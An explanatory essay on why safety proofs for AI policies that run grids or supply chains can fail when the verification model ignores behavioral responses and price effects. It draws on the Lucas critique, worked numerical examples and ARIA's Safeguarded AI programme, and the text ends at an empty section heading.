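# How behavioral responses and price changes undermine AI policies verified on partial models

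## What a verified policy guarantees and what its model holds fixed

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case a model allows, whereas ordinary testing checks only some cases. Engineers have used it on aircraft controllers and operating-system software. In the last few years, some AI researchers have argued for extending it to AI systems that would help run parts of the economy, such as an electricity grid or the supply of medicines. They would verify the system's policy, the rule that maps its observations to its actions.

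A proof about an AI policy for a power grid applies to a model of the grid, but people on the real grid react to the policy. Factories reschedule shifts when tariffs change, rival suppliers change their bids, and the resulting price changes affect people who never dealt with the AI system. If the model leaves these reactions out, a correct proof can still give the wrong result for the real grid. Economists have long measured such reactions, but people who verify software have mostly had no need to.

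### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the approach its name and a definition. A guaranteed safe AI system carries a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components produce between them. The world model is a mathematical description of the environment: given a state of the world and an action, it returns what may happen next. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, for instance that the chance of a blackout within a year stays below one in ten thousand. The verifier proves that the policy meets the specification in the world model, or proves a ceiling on the probability that it fails. (The definition also admits weaker assurances, such as an estimate that becomes correct only in the limit of unlimited computation.)

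A world model lets the guarantee cover a policy's effects outside the machine. Without one, a verifier can check relations between inputs and outputs, such as that a controller never orders a generator above its rated power, but it cannot check that the lights stay on. A certificate based on a world model is conditional. It guarantees that the policy meets the specification with at least the stated probability if the world behaves in one of the ways the model allows. It does not show that the world will behave in one of those ways.

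Dalrymple and colleagues were aware of this. Their definition says the model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and where feasible should over-approximate them, meaning it should allow for more than will really happen. Read strictly, that includes other people's reactions. If a grid controller leads factories to move their shifts, and the new shifts raise the risk of a blackout, the move is a relevant effect. A fixed-behavior model assumes that other people's actions or market prices do not depend on the policy under test, so it falls short of the definition whenever those actions or prices matter to safety.

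Dalrymple and colleagues concede that this demand is hard to meet. Engineers have built adequate models by hand where they know or control the environment, as with aircraft. But for AI systems that interact directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, the researchers write that sufficiently accurate models may be impossible to build entirely by hand. They propose having machines learn the model in such cases, but warn that many learning methods are prone to confident mistakes in novel situations. Deploying a new policy creates a novel situation for everyone it affects. They also suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviors for each person and having it check them all.

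They also give three replies to the broader objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include its own uncertainty. Second, any AI system that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every safety strategy rests on assumptions, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second reply hardly applies to a grid controller, which could cause harm through factory owners' reactions without being able to foresee them. The third is the most useful, but it holds only if somebody writes the relevant assumption down.

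The paper's formal definition makes this assumption easy to miss because it treats the world model as a function of the current state and action, but not of the policy. Yet people often react to a rule as a whole. A driver who has learned that autonomous cars always give way will cut in front of one before it has done anything. The formalism can represent this behavior, but only if the modeler includes the driver's knowledge of the policy in the state. A modeler who describes the state by positions and speeds, or by voltages and stock levels, will omit that knowledge without noticing.

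### The response error

Let π stand for the policy and b for the behavior of everybody else: what they buy, how they drive, what they bid. Write J(π, b) for the outcome that the specification constrains. Modelers usually take behavior from records made before the policy existed. Call that behavior b₀. The proof then covers

J(π, b₀),

while deployment yields

J(π, b(π)),

where b(π) is what people do once π is running. The response error is the difference:

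response error = J(π, b(π)) − J(π, b₀).

In an invented example, a depot supplies a drug to pharmacies and restocks every week, and the specification requires that it never run out. The records show pharmacies ordering at most 20 boxes a week in total, in a period when the depot always started the week with 40. An AI policy cuts the starting stock to 24, and the verifier proves that at least 4 boxes will remain at the end of any week. Pharmacists then notice that the depot is holding less stock, and some of them order ahead in case it runs out. Orders reach 26 boxes, 2 more than the depot has. J was supposed to be at least 4 but was −2, so the response error is −6. The proof is valid, but it assumed that pharmacists would keep ordering as they had before, and the policy changed how they ordered.

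The specification still holds if the safety margin under b₀ is at least as large as the harmful part of the response. Here the margin was 4 and the response used 6, so the specification failed. Optimization increases this risk because it removes unused margin. An optimizer set to hold as little stock as the proof permits would have cut the depot to 20 boxes, and a single extra order would then have broken the specification. The response can also be harmless, since pharmacists who came to trust the new system might order less than before. Even then, a claim that the policy is *optimal* may fail, because a harmless response can still make another policy better.

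### What happens to a guarantee when the model is slightly wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues do offer a simple way to discount a guarantee for errors in the model. Suppose the specification covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets the specification in the model then meets it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The model gets the first step right with probability at least 1 − ε. Given that, it gets the second right with probability at least 1 − ε, and so on, so it is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If it is, the proof applies. The probability of avoiding harm may be higher, since the model can be wrong at some steps without causing harm.

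With ε at one in a thousand, the floor falls to 90 percent after 100 steps and 37 percent after 1,000. A controller that acts every hour takes 8,760 steps in a year, so keeping the floor at 99 percent for a year requires an ε of about one in 870,000.

A larger difficulty is that the formula needs the model's error rate, ε, under the chosen policy, while data gathered earlier give the error rate under whatever policy was running then. Suppose those data show the model failing in one hour out of 10,000. Over a week of 168 hours, the floor appears to be 98.3 percent. If people's reactions to the new policy raise the true error rate to one hour in 100, the floor is really 18.5 percent. Collecting more of the old data would make the first figure more precise but would not help estimate the second. Reactions can also be uneven over time. When the error rate differs from step to step, the floor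 is the product of all the terms (1 − εₜ), so one day on which most customers switch tariffs can bring it close to zero.

Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of this when arguing against relying on tests alone. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, one might infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. But human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and the inference might then no longer hold. The objection applies equally to a world model whose simulated drivers, or whose ε, come from the same million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues also say in a footnote that using powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, so one should assume the data will shift. The economist Robert Lucas made a closely related argument about public policy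 in 1976. A monitor that compares the model with incoming observations can catch such a shift, but only once it has begun.

### Terms for describing reactions

Working out b(π) is a standard economics problem. A *best response* is the action that serves a participant best, given what the others do. For example, a commuter who takes the back road because the main road is jammed is best-responding, but the back road may stop being the best choice if enough other drivers take it too. The simplest model of b(π) assumes that everyone best-responds to the policy, although real people do so approximately, late, or not at all.

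A *price taker* is a participant whose own trades are too small to move the price, such as a family buying a liter of milk. Whether an AI policy is a price taker can depend on its scale. A policy that controls one home battery cannot move the price of electricity, but the same policy might if it controlled a million batteries.

*Elasticity* is the percentage change in the quantity people buy or sell for each one percent change in price. If a bus company raises fares by 10 percent and ridership falls by 4 percent, the elasticity of demand is −0.4. A model in which demand does not depend on price implicitly sets this elasticity to zero, a value researchers can check against data.

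*Partial equilibrium* analysis studies one market and holds all others fixed, while *general equilibrium* analysis lets all linked markets adjust together. If a frost ruins the coffee harvest, a partial analysis covers only the new price of coffee. A general analysis also covers how coffee drinkers switch to tea, raising its price, and how some then switch back to coffee. The partial answer is often good enough, but whether it is enough for a safety proof depends on the proof's margin for error.

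### ARIA's attempt to verify grids and supply chains

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, set out to try this framework on systems of this kind. Its programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), first appeared in February 2024 and listed balancing electricity grids and managing supply chains among the possible demonstrations. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI system act only within verified limits. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gave the budget as £59 million over four years and illustrated the possible savings with the cost of balancing Britain's grid, which was £7 billion in 2022/3.

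In the thesis, Dalrymple wanted to connect models from different fields rather than treat the grid as a closed system. His example was a lockdown that changes the pattern of demand for power, where people's behavior changes for reasons outside the grid. If the controller itself changes what people do, the model also needs a link from the policy back to demand.

Two ARIA-funded projects show how much behavior these applications involve. SAGEflex, which ran at the University of Oxford from 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026, studied how to coordinate the millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries due to join the British power system over the next decade. Central control of so many devices is infeasible, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page, so the team used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI agents learn by trial and error alongside one another.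 The page identifies the method's lack of safety guarantees as the barrier to industrial adoption. The key outputs listed in PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the laboratory's own summary, do not include a safety certificate. They are a method for coordinating large populations of devices under network limits and uncertainty, and a demonstration that AI data centers could help steady the grid's frequency.

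The other project, SAILS, is led by people from the start-up HASH and deals with pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing tools with industrial partners. Interviews are a sensible place to start because they can reveal habits that order records do not show, but they still describe how people behave under current arrangements.

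Dalrymple then stopped the programme's machine-learning track. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview of 28 November 2025, he explained that general-purpose AI models were improving faster than he had expected and that he thought they would soon supply many of the needed capabilities. In 2026 ARIA moved the main focus of its applications work to cybersecurity. It again cited the pace of progress, which it said had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. It dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, which include grids and supply chains, but let the first-round projects run to completion.

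In her revised thesis of May 2026, the new programme director, Nora Ammann, moved £18 million from machine learning to verification tools. In *Safeguarded AI*, she added a second reason for the change, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. None of these explanations mentions the difficulty of modeling people, so the change isn't evidence that anyone tried to do so and failed, though it did delay a test of whether the difficulty can be overcome. Attackers adapt too, but a security proof can cover every move that a stated threat model allows, and it seldom has to predict a market price.

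Ammann still lists energy dispatch and supply-chain management as possible domains. She also lists macroeconomic modeling, but under scientific modeling, where she says the goal is not certified autonomy. The subjects in that group have uncertain causal structure, and she suggests that verification there may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. The 2024 paper has a similar concession about the world economy.

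For now, the Safeguarded AI programme's funding is going to software. Its first cybersecurity call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), is dated 20 May 2026. The latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a rolling call that opened on 4 September 2026, with a first cut-off on 31 October and decisions due on 30 November. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and one of Ammann's open questions is whether progress will justify another call for applications before then.

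## The Lucas critique of models fitted under an earlier policy

The drug depot's records described pharmacists who were used to a well-stocked depot. Economists met the same problem on a national scale in the 1970s, when governments used statistical models fitted to postwar data to help decide on taxes and interest rates. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that these models could not predict the effects of a new policy, however well they forecast under the old one. Economists now call this the Lucas critique.

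### The inflation example

In the data of the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. This relationship, known as the Phillips curve, seemed to show that a government could create jobs by accepting higher inflation. The economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected that workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs would then disappear.

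Suppose they are right, and the true relationship, in percent, is

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Only surprise inflation lowers unemployment. Suppose also that for years people have expected 2 percent, while actual inflation has wandered around that figure. A statistician who plots the data will find

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation.

The line fits perfectly, and no one can tell from the data that its intercept of 6 is 5 plus half of expected inflation. A government that wants 3 percent unemployment concludes from the line that it needs 6 percent inflation. At first the policy works, because people still expect 2 percent inflation. When they expect 4 percent, unemployment is back up to 4 percent, and when they expect 6 percent, it is 5 percent, where it would have been without the policy. The response error is 5 − 3, or 2 percentage points. The fitted line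 has moved up to 8 − 0.5 × inflation, so a government that insists on 3 percent unemployment now needs 10 percent inflation, and will need more later.

A verifier that checks the specification "unemployment stays below 4 percent" against the original line can prove that steady inflation of 5 percent meets it, because the line predicts 3.5 percent unemployment at that rate. In the true economy, no steady rate of inflation keeps unemployment below 4 percent.

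Events in the United States seemed to support the objection. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, a history of the dispute by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), reports that inflation reached 12 percent in December 1974 and unemployment reached 9 percent a month later. But oil prices had also jumped, and some of the economists whose models were being criticized, including Lawrence Klein and Alan Blinder, doubted that changed expectations explained much of what happened in the 1970s.

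### Lucas's formal statement

The models that Lucas attacked have the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y is the state of the economy, x contains policy variables such as tax rates, ε represents random shocks, and θ is the list of coefficients that econometricians estimate, like the 6 and the −0.5 above. To compare policies, they fed different paths of x into the equation and kept θ the same.

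But θ summarizes decisions. It reflects how much households save and when firms buy machines, and those decisions depend on what people expect. Keeping θ fixed while x changes amounts to assuming that people's views of the future stay the same when the future itself does not. Lucas therefore wrote policy as a rule with parameters λ, and let the coefficients depend on it:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

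y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t)),

where η is random disturbance in the policy itself. A change in λ now acts twice, through the path of x and through θ. In the terms used for the response error, λ describes the policy π and θ(λ) the behavior b(π). The standard method combined the new λ with the old θ, which gives J(π, b₀).

Accurate short-term forecasts don't show that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas conceded that the big models forecast well over a few quarters, but noted that forecasters kept refitting the equations and adjusting the intercepts whenever recent errors ran in one direction. If a model's coefficients drift, its errors next quarter can be small while the uncertainty about a policy's long-run effect is unlimited. The same applies to a world model that scores well on held-out data from the old policy. Retraining it after a shift is similar to the forecasters'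 adjustments.

### How large the error was in Lucas's examples

His simplest case is consumption. People spend according to the income they expect over the long run, and when income varies in its usual way a weighted average of past incomes is a good guide to it. An equation that predicts spending from past incomes will then fit well. Suppose the government announces a permanent supplement of $1,000 a year, and people spend 90 percent of long-run income. Anyone who understands the announcement spends $900 more straight away. The fitted equation has to wait for the money to show up in past incomes. In year n after the first, it predicts an increase of

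$900 × (1 − βwⁿ⁺¹),

where β is the weight people give to next year's income relative to this year's, and w is how slowly past incomes fade from the average. With β at 0.95 and w at 0.7 (values picked for illustration), the prediction is about $300 in the first year and $800 in the sixth. This error fades, but Lucas showed that with a supplement that grows at a steady rate it never does.

The tax credit for business investment gave him larger numbers. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits on the assumption that firms treat every tax change as permanent. Governments use the credit against recessions, though, precisely because it is temporary and firms will hurry to buy before it ends. In Lucas's model, switching the credit on raises the stock of machines that firms want in proportion to

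1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ),

where r is the cost of capital, δ the yearly rate at which machines wear out, p the chance that a credit now in force will still be there next year, and q the chance that an absent credit will arrive next year. With r at 0.14 and δ at 0.15, a permanent credit (p = 1, q = 0) gives 0.29. One that comes often and never lasts (p = 0, q = 1) gives 1.99, about seven times as much. In a more realistic case the credit lasts one year and then stays away for five on average, which gives 1.31, or 4.5 times the standard estimate. He noted that the ratio would probably shrink if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

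There is some evidence that the critique applies to the investment tax credit. In *Investment, Taxation, and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Dufour fitted a version of the Hall–Jorgenson model to American data for 1956–1972 and looked for breaks without specifying their form in advance. The main break came with the first use of the credit, which he dated to 1964–1966, and after it the model predicted too little investment. Firms' reactions made the policy stronger than expected, so an error in predicting responses doesn't always mean that a policy achieves less than predicted. In a power grid, however, a demand response 4.5 times the predicted size could be as dangerous as no response.

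Lucas's third example was the Phillips curve, and there the slope can move as well as the intercept. Each seller sees the price in their own market but not the general price level, and has to guess whether a rise means better business or just inflation. The share of a price surprise that sellers treat as better business is

τ² / (σ² + τ²),

where τ² measures how much prices vary between markets and σ² how unpredictable the general price level is. If the two are equal, sellers respond to half of the surprise. If policy makes the price level four times as unpredictable (in variance), they respond to a fifth.

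### The cure and the objections to it

The remedy is to model people's preferences, firms' technology and everyone's budget limits, which supposedly do not change when policy does. A modeler can combine these with a theory of expectations to work out the best decisions under any proposed rule, and so compute θ(λ) instead of estimating θ from past data. In the inflation example, this means keeping the true equation and adding that people expect the inflation the policy delivers. Unemployment is then 5 percent at every steady inflation rate, so the model no longer implies that policymakers can get lower unemployment by accepting higher steady inflation. Economists call the preference and technology parameters "deep". The standard models built on them are dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which simulate a whole economy of forward-looking households and firms under random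 shocks.

Lucas argued that people's responses to a policy become predictable only when they and the modeler share a view of the rule in force. He thought economists could assess stable, well-understood rules but not a series of unannounced decisions. Even a fixed AI policy may fail this condition if the people it affects cannot tell what it will do, or if its owner replaces it every month.

A more basic objection is that the "deep" parameters, which are supposed to stay fixed when policy changes, may not. Many DSGE models give each firm a fixed chance of being able to change its price in any quarter, but a shopkeeper would reprice more often with inflation at 30 percent than at 2 percent. Goutsmedt and colleagues report constant disputes over whether this assumption, and a similar one for wage contracts, still holds after a change of policy. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), a post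 on the economics blog Uneasy Money, goes further and argues that in pure theory even demand curves depend on the state of the whole economy. Technology also changes over time, as Lucas acknowledged in a footnote. And if a modeler gets the structure wrong from the beginning, re-solving the model under the new policy gives precise results that don't describe the actual economy.

Practice has remained mixed. When Goutsmedt and colleagues wrote, the French Treasury was using one DSGE model and one that was not explicitly built up from individual decisions. Klein accepted that behavior changes with policy but wanted to study empirically how people form expectations, whereas Lucas assumed that people know the true probabilities.

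The econometrician Christopher Sims objected to the critique's thought experiment, in which policy switches permanently from one rule to another. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) summarizes his view that such a switch is unrealistic. People know that governments change course and already attach probabilities to a range of possible rules. On this view, a rule that looks new to a statistician is one more draw from that range, so an ordinary policy change should shift behavior very little. This seems right for a central bank that tightens somewhat more than its predecessor did. It is much less reassuring about the first automated controller on a grid, because people have no such range in mind for it.

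### Tests of how much behavior shifts

The Lucas critique became famous long before anyone knew how much it mattered. Goutsmedt and colleagues report that in 1995 Neil Ericsson and John Irons built a database of journal articles that cited Lucas, to find the ones that had tested his claim against data.

Estimates of how the Federal Reserve sets interest rates showed clear changes since 1960. In one pair of estimates, the Fed raised rates by 0.81 points for each extra point of inflation before 1980, and by 1.53 points after 1987. Yet simple models that predict the economy from its own past, the kind Lucas warned about, often looked stable across the same decades. Rudebusch, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, wanted to explain this apparent stability.

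To see whether both could be true, he simulated economies where he knew the critique applied. He varied how forward-looking households and firms were, from modestly to extremely. Each simulated history ran for 120 quarters under an early Federal Reserve rule and 120 under a later one, and people recognized and believed the new rule at once. He used three pairs of estimated rules, adjusting some to keep the economy stable, and drew 5,000 histories for each combination. Then he fitted the simple model to both halves and applied a standard test for a change in its coefficients, which finds a change 5 percent of the time when there is none.

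The test detected a change in 6 percent of histories in the median case and 15.8 percent at most. A weak test could explain these low rates, so he also compared the coefficients directly. The sum of the coefficients on past inflation, a common measure of how persistent inflation is, differed by at most 0.18 between policy rules. The main exception was an economy in which spending reacts strongly to interest rates. In a simpler, extremely forward-looking version of the model, doubling that reaction widened the spread of one output coefficient across rules from 0.28 to 0.42.

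This is good evidence that moderate changes in monetary policy needn't invalidate a simple model. But Rudebusch left constant terms out of his equations, and he notes that a lower inflation target would shift them in the way Lucas described. In the inflation example only the constant changes, from 6 to 8, so this design would have missed the failure entirely.

Other results are mixed. Rudebusch cites a 1989 study in which John Taylor compared fixed and floating exchange rates in an estimated model and also found modest effects. In 2001, Jesper Lindé found significant shifts in simulated data. Rudebusch objects that Lindé's artificial economy fits real fluctuations poorly and that its central bank follows a rule for the money supply. His objection is reasonable for monetary policy, but it also means the size of the effect depends on which economy one simulates.

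Real data from a policy change suggest that how well a model fitted under the earlier policy holds up also depends on the market. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker turned abruptly against inflation. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little sign of a direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but a substantial one on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. One plausible reason is that bond traders can reprice within minutes of an announcement, whereas many wages are fixed by contract and workers may wait to see whether the central bank follows through. A model that assumed fixed behavior would have held up for a couple of years in the labor market but not in the bond market.

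### Can a transformer learn its way around the problem?

Econometricians in the 1970s mostly had linear equations with few coefficients. In December 2025, arpitrage (the newsletter of the economist Arpit Gupta) and Imas published *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, a blog post with code. It tested whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, could do better than these equations.

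They simulated many economies from a New Keynesian model, a small DSGE model in which prices adjust slowly and a central bank sets interest rates. They trained the transformer to predict output, inflation and the interest rate from each economy's parameters and random shocks, then tested it on parameter values not used in training. Over 50 periods, its predictions nearly matched the true paths, falling slightly short only at the extreme peaks and troughs. A linear model of the older kind had a mean squared error about ten times as large.

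A harder test applied a single shock to the unseen economy and traced the effects. The transformer usually predicted the initial direction correctly and the long-run size roughly, but its predictions swung back and forth too much and sometimes had the wrong sign. arpitrage and Imas concluded that it had not fully learned the structure of the economy and that the Lucas critique still applies.

The newsletter whymacro, in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, replied that the good results were to be expected. A New Keynesian model is a function that turns parameters and shocks into outcomes. The transformer had received both the parameters and the shocks, which no economist observes, so it had learned to solve a known model. The test parameters also came from the same distribution as the training parameters, and performance deteriorated when Apoorva Lal moved them further outside that range.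 arpitrage and Imas answered the first point by adding a version that received only the outcomes, and it beat a Kalman filter, a standard method for inferring hidden states from noisy data. But whymacro noted that the filter had data from only one series.

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, ran a stricter test by training transformers and simpler learners on economies simulated under a single policy rule and then changing the rule. The table gives the transformer's error in predicting one period ahead, scaled so that 1 is roughly one standard deviation of the training data. In the last column, the training data came from the same economic model, but under many rules and with larger shocks.

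| Policy change in the simulated economy | Error, trained on the old rule only | Error, trained on many rules |
|---|---|---|
| Central bank reacts twice as strongly to inflation (New Keynesian) | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Higher and more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefit | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Tighter carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |

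The New Keynesian change is harmless because a stricter central bank keeps the economy within a narrower part of the range it already covered. The other four changes move the economy outside its earlier range. This means arpitrage and Imas tested a fairly mild kind of economy, and Xu's result may also help explain why Rudebusch found so little instability in similar models.

As Xu states, the many rules in training covered the ones in the test, so the last column does not show a solution. Generating such data requires a correct model of the economy. If that model is wrong, the transformer will learn its mistakes where no real observations exist to correct them.

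Training on real data as well does not remove the difficulty. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (Chib and Tan, 2025) trained a transformer on a mix of simulated and actual American data to predict which tenth of its historical range each of seven variables would fall into next. The transformer was right 71 percent of the time for the interest rate, compared with 48 percent for a standard statistical model. But the whymacro post points out that it also put high confidence on extreme deflation just before the largest surge in inflation since the 1980s. These results measure forecasting skill, which Lucas had already granted to the models he criticized.

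Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, combine the two approaches because they consider learning an economy's dynamics from data alone still too difficult. Economic theory supplies the economy-wide equations, and a neural network learns household behavior by imitating recorded choices. Forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8 percent of actual output, consumption and productive capital. The researchers then let a language model test tax policies on this world model before choosing one, and simulated output in 2025 was 8.89 percent higher than when the language model chose directly. The simulated households react to changed conditions, but by rules learned from people who lived under the old taxes. The gain comes from the same simulation that the language model used to choose its policy, so it estimates J(π, b₀) and does not show how real households would respond.

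## When prices can be treated as fixed

Lucas's examples were public policies that reached a whole country. Most AI policies are smaller, and a modeler can often ignore the reactions to them. Assuming fixed prices is safe for a policy that runs one home battery but not for one that runs a million, and a short formula gives a first estimate of the size at which the assumption stops being safe.

### The price-impact formula

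Suppose a policy adds purchases equal to a share s of everything a market trades, and the price rises by a fraction p. Sellers respond by offering more, and other buyers respond by cutting back. Between them, these two responses have to free up what the policy buys, so

s = supply elasticity × p + |demand elasticity| × p,

which gives

p = s / (supply elasticity + |demand elasticity|).

With a supply elasticity of 0.2 and a demand elasticity of −0.05, purchases equal to 1 percent of the market raise the price by 4 percent. Supply and demand both respond weakly to price, so it takes a proportionally larger price rise to accommodate the purchases. With elasticities ten times as large, the same purchases would raise the price by only 0.4 percent.

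Berry, Roberts and Schlenker (2012), in *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities*, applied the formula to an American rule requiring ethanol in motor fuel. They treated the rule as diverting about 5 percent of the world's maize, wheat, rice and soybeans, measured in calories. To estimate the elasticities, they used harvest shocks, mostly due to weather, which shift supply in one year and the demand for restocking in the next. They estimated elasticities of 0.11 for supply and −0.05 for demand, which give a price rise of 31 percent. Other versions of their statistical model gave rises between 29 and 39 percent.

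Berry and colleagues report that Carter, Rausser and Smith, using a different method, also found that the rule had raised American corn prices by roughly 30 percent. Roberts and Schlenker (2013), in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, put the rise at 20 percent if a third of the diverted crop comes back as animal feed. The formula gives about the same result when s drops from 5 percent to 3.3 percent.

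Uncertainty about the elasticities raises the expected price change. Berry and colleagues drew a million pairs of elasticities from their estimated distribution, and the average price change was higher than the one calculated from the best estimates. To see why, suppose the two elasticities add up to either 0.1 or 0.2, with equal probability. At the average sum, 0.15, a 1 percent share moves the price by 6.7 percent. But the price change is 10 percent if the sum is 0.1 and 5 percent if it is 0.2, which averages 7.5 percent. A verifier that needs an upper bound on the price change should use 10 percent.

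### Where the formula breaks down

The formula is a straight-line approximation. It works when the share is small, the elasticities stay about the same over the range of the price change, and sellers compete instead of deliberately raising prices. Even for a 5 percent share, it somewhat underestimates the price rise, giving 31 percent instead of the exact 36 percent when the elasticities are constant at 0.11 and −0.05.

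The elasticities also have to match the policy's time span. Farmers have a season to plant more corn, but a power plant may have only minutes to raise its output. A factory that would move a shift next month may be unable to move one tonight.

The electricity supply curve gets steep near full capacity. Grid operators generally call on the cheapest plants first, and in most hours a slightly more expensive one is available to meet extra demand. Once every plant is running at full capacity, the supply elasticity is zero and all of the adjustment has to come from buyers. The 1 percent purchase that moved the price by 4 percent now moves it by 1 / 0.05, or 20 percent. If buyers can't react within the hour either, the formula divides by zero. In practice, the price jumps to the market's price ceiling or the operator cuts off some customers.

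A full transmission line has a similar effect because it shrinks the market. Many American wholesale markets set a separate price at each point on the network, and the prices at two points diverge when the line between them fills up. A 50 MW load is 0.1 percent of a 50,000 MW grid, so its price effect is 0.4 percent with the first pair of elasticities. If the load is in a town that uses 500 MW and the line into town is full, its share is 10 percent and the price effect is 40 percent, or more if the town has few power plants of its own.

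The policy itself may also congest the line. In *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap*, Pan, Alexakis and Konstantinou (2026) simulated 11 data-center sites in Texas whose operators move computing jobs to sites and hours with cheap power. They counted congested line-hours, the number of congested lines summed over every hour of a week. Letting operators delay jobs cut the count by 33.5 percent, and letting them move running jobs between sites cut it by 15.5 percent. Allowing both raised it by 0.1 percent compared with allowing neither, even though operators saved the most money that way. Pan and colleagues suggest that demand may have concentrated at the same cheap sites and hours. Checking the network limits against last year's power flows would not have revealed this.

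### A battery example

A battery earns money by buying power when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Suppose that batteries in some region buy x MW for an hour off-peak and sell it for an hour at the peak. Their buying raises the off-peak price and their selling lowers the peak price. In dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh),

off-peak price = 40 + 0.01x

peak price = 100 − 0.01x

spread = 60 − 0.02x.

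If the region uses 20,000 MW off-peak, the slope of the first line corresponds to elasticities that add up to 0.2.

| MW traded | Off-peak price | Peak price | Actual spread | Spread in a fixed-price model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41 | 99 | 58 | 60 |
| 500 | 45 | 95 | 50 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| 1,500 | 55 | 85 | 30 | 60 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |

The response error is −0.02x for a fleet of x MW. If a lender wants a certificate that the spread will stay at 50 or above, a verifier with a fixed-price model will issue one for a fleet of any size, but the certificate is true only up to 500 MW. The spread falls to zero at 3,000 MW, and real batteries would stop trading before then because they lose some of the energy they store. If they return 85 percent of what they take in, trading stops being profitable at about 2,600 MW.

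Splitting the fleet among several owners makes the problem harder to notice. Suppose six owners with 100 MW each verify their own policies. One owner alone would reduce the spread to 58, well above the limit. All six together reduce it to 48, so all six certificates are wrong, even though no owner was careless with its own battery.

A fixed-price model also leads a large owner to make bad decisions. Total revenue, x × (60 − 0.02x), peaks at $45,000 for each hour's trade, when the owner uses 1,500 MW. An owner with 2,000 MW who thinks the spread is fixed at 60 will use all of it and earn $40,000. Holding back 500 MW would earn $5,000 more, but this would be an exercise of market power at other people's expense.

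### Why small price errors often cost society little

The envelope argument gives economists a good reason to tolerate small errors about prices. In a competitive market with no taxes or pollution, the price equals both the seller's cost of the last unit and its value to the buyer. If a policy changes the price slightly, a few units will go to different buyers or come from different plants, but the total benefit hardly changes because each of those units was worth almost exactly what it cost. The price change also transfers money between buyers and sellers, which doesn't affect the total.

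In the battery example, the first megawatt takes power worth $40 and delivers it when it is worth $100, a gain of $60. Each further megawatt adds slightly less, and x MW together add

60x − 0.01x².

A fixed-price model estimates the gain from a policy of x MW as $60x. At 100 MW, it overstates the gain by $100 out of $6,000, or less than 2 percent. At 1,000 MW, it overstates the gain by $10,000 out of $60,000, or about 17 percent. The error grows with the square of the policy's size, so it is negligible when the policy is small. Economists call this kind of error second-order.

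The argument applies to the total, though, not to any one group. Adding 100 MW of batteries raises the off-peak price by $1, so in a 20,000 MW market buyers pay sellers about $20,000 more in that hour. That is over three times the entire gain from the batteries, which matters if the specification is supposed to protect poor households. The argument also doesn't apply to a fixed limit, such as the lender's minimum spread of 50. The spread falls by 2 cents with every megawatt, starting with the first, so a policy can be very close to optimal and still break a safety limit because of its effect on prices.

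Existing distortions make the loss first-order, which means it shrinks only in proportion to the size of the policy. Suppose that 80 of the 100 MW come from coal plants generating more and 20 from other buyers using less. Each MWh from coal does $30 of damage that nobody pays for, and the peak power that the batteries replace does none. The damage is $2,400, or 24 times the second-order error. Halving the fleet halves the damage to $1,200, while the second-order error drops to a quarter, $25. The fixed-price model omits the damage because it treats $40 as the full cost of the power.

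Taxes work the same way. With a tax of $10 per unit, the last buyer values the product at $10 more than it costs to make, so society loses $10 for each sale that a price rise prevents. A seller with market power who keeps the price above cost creates the same gap. Electricity markets often have at least one of these distortions, so a modeler should check for them before relying on the envelope argument there.

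### Studies of price-taking and price-making batteries

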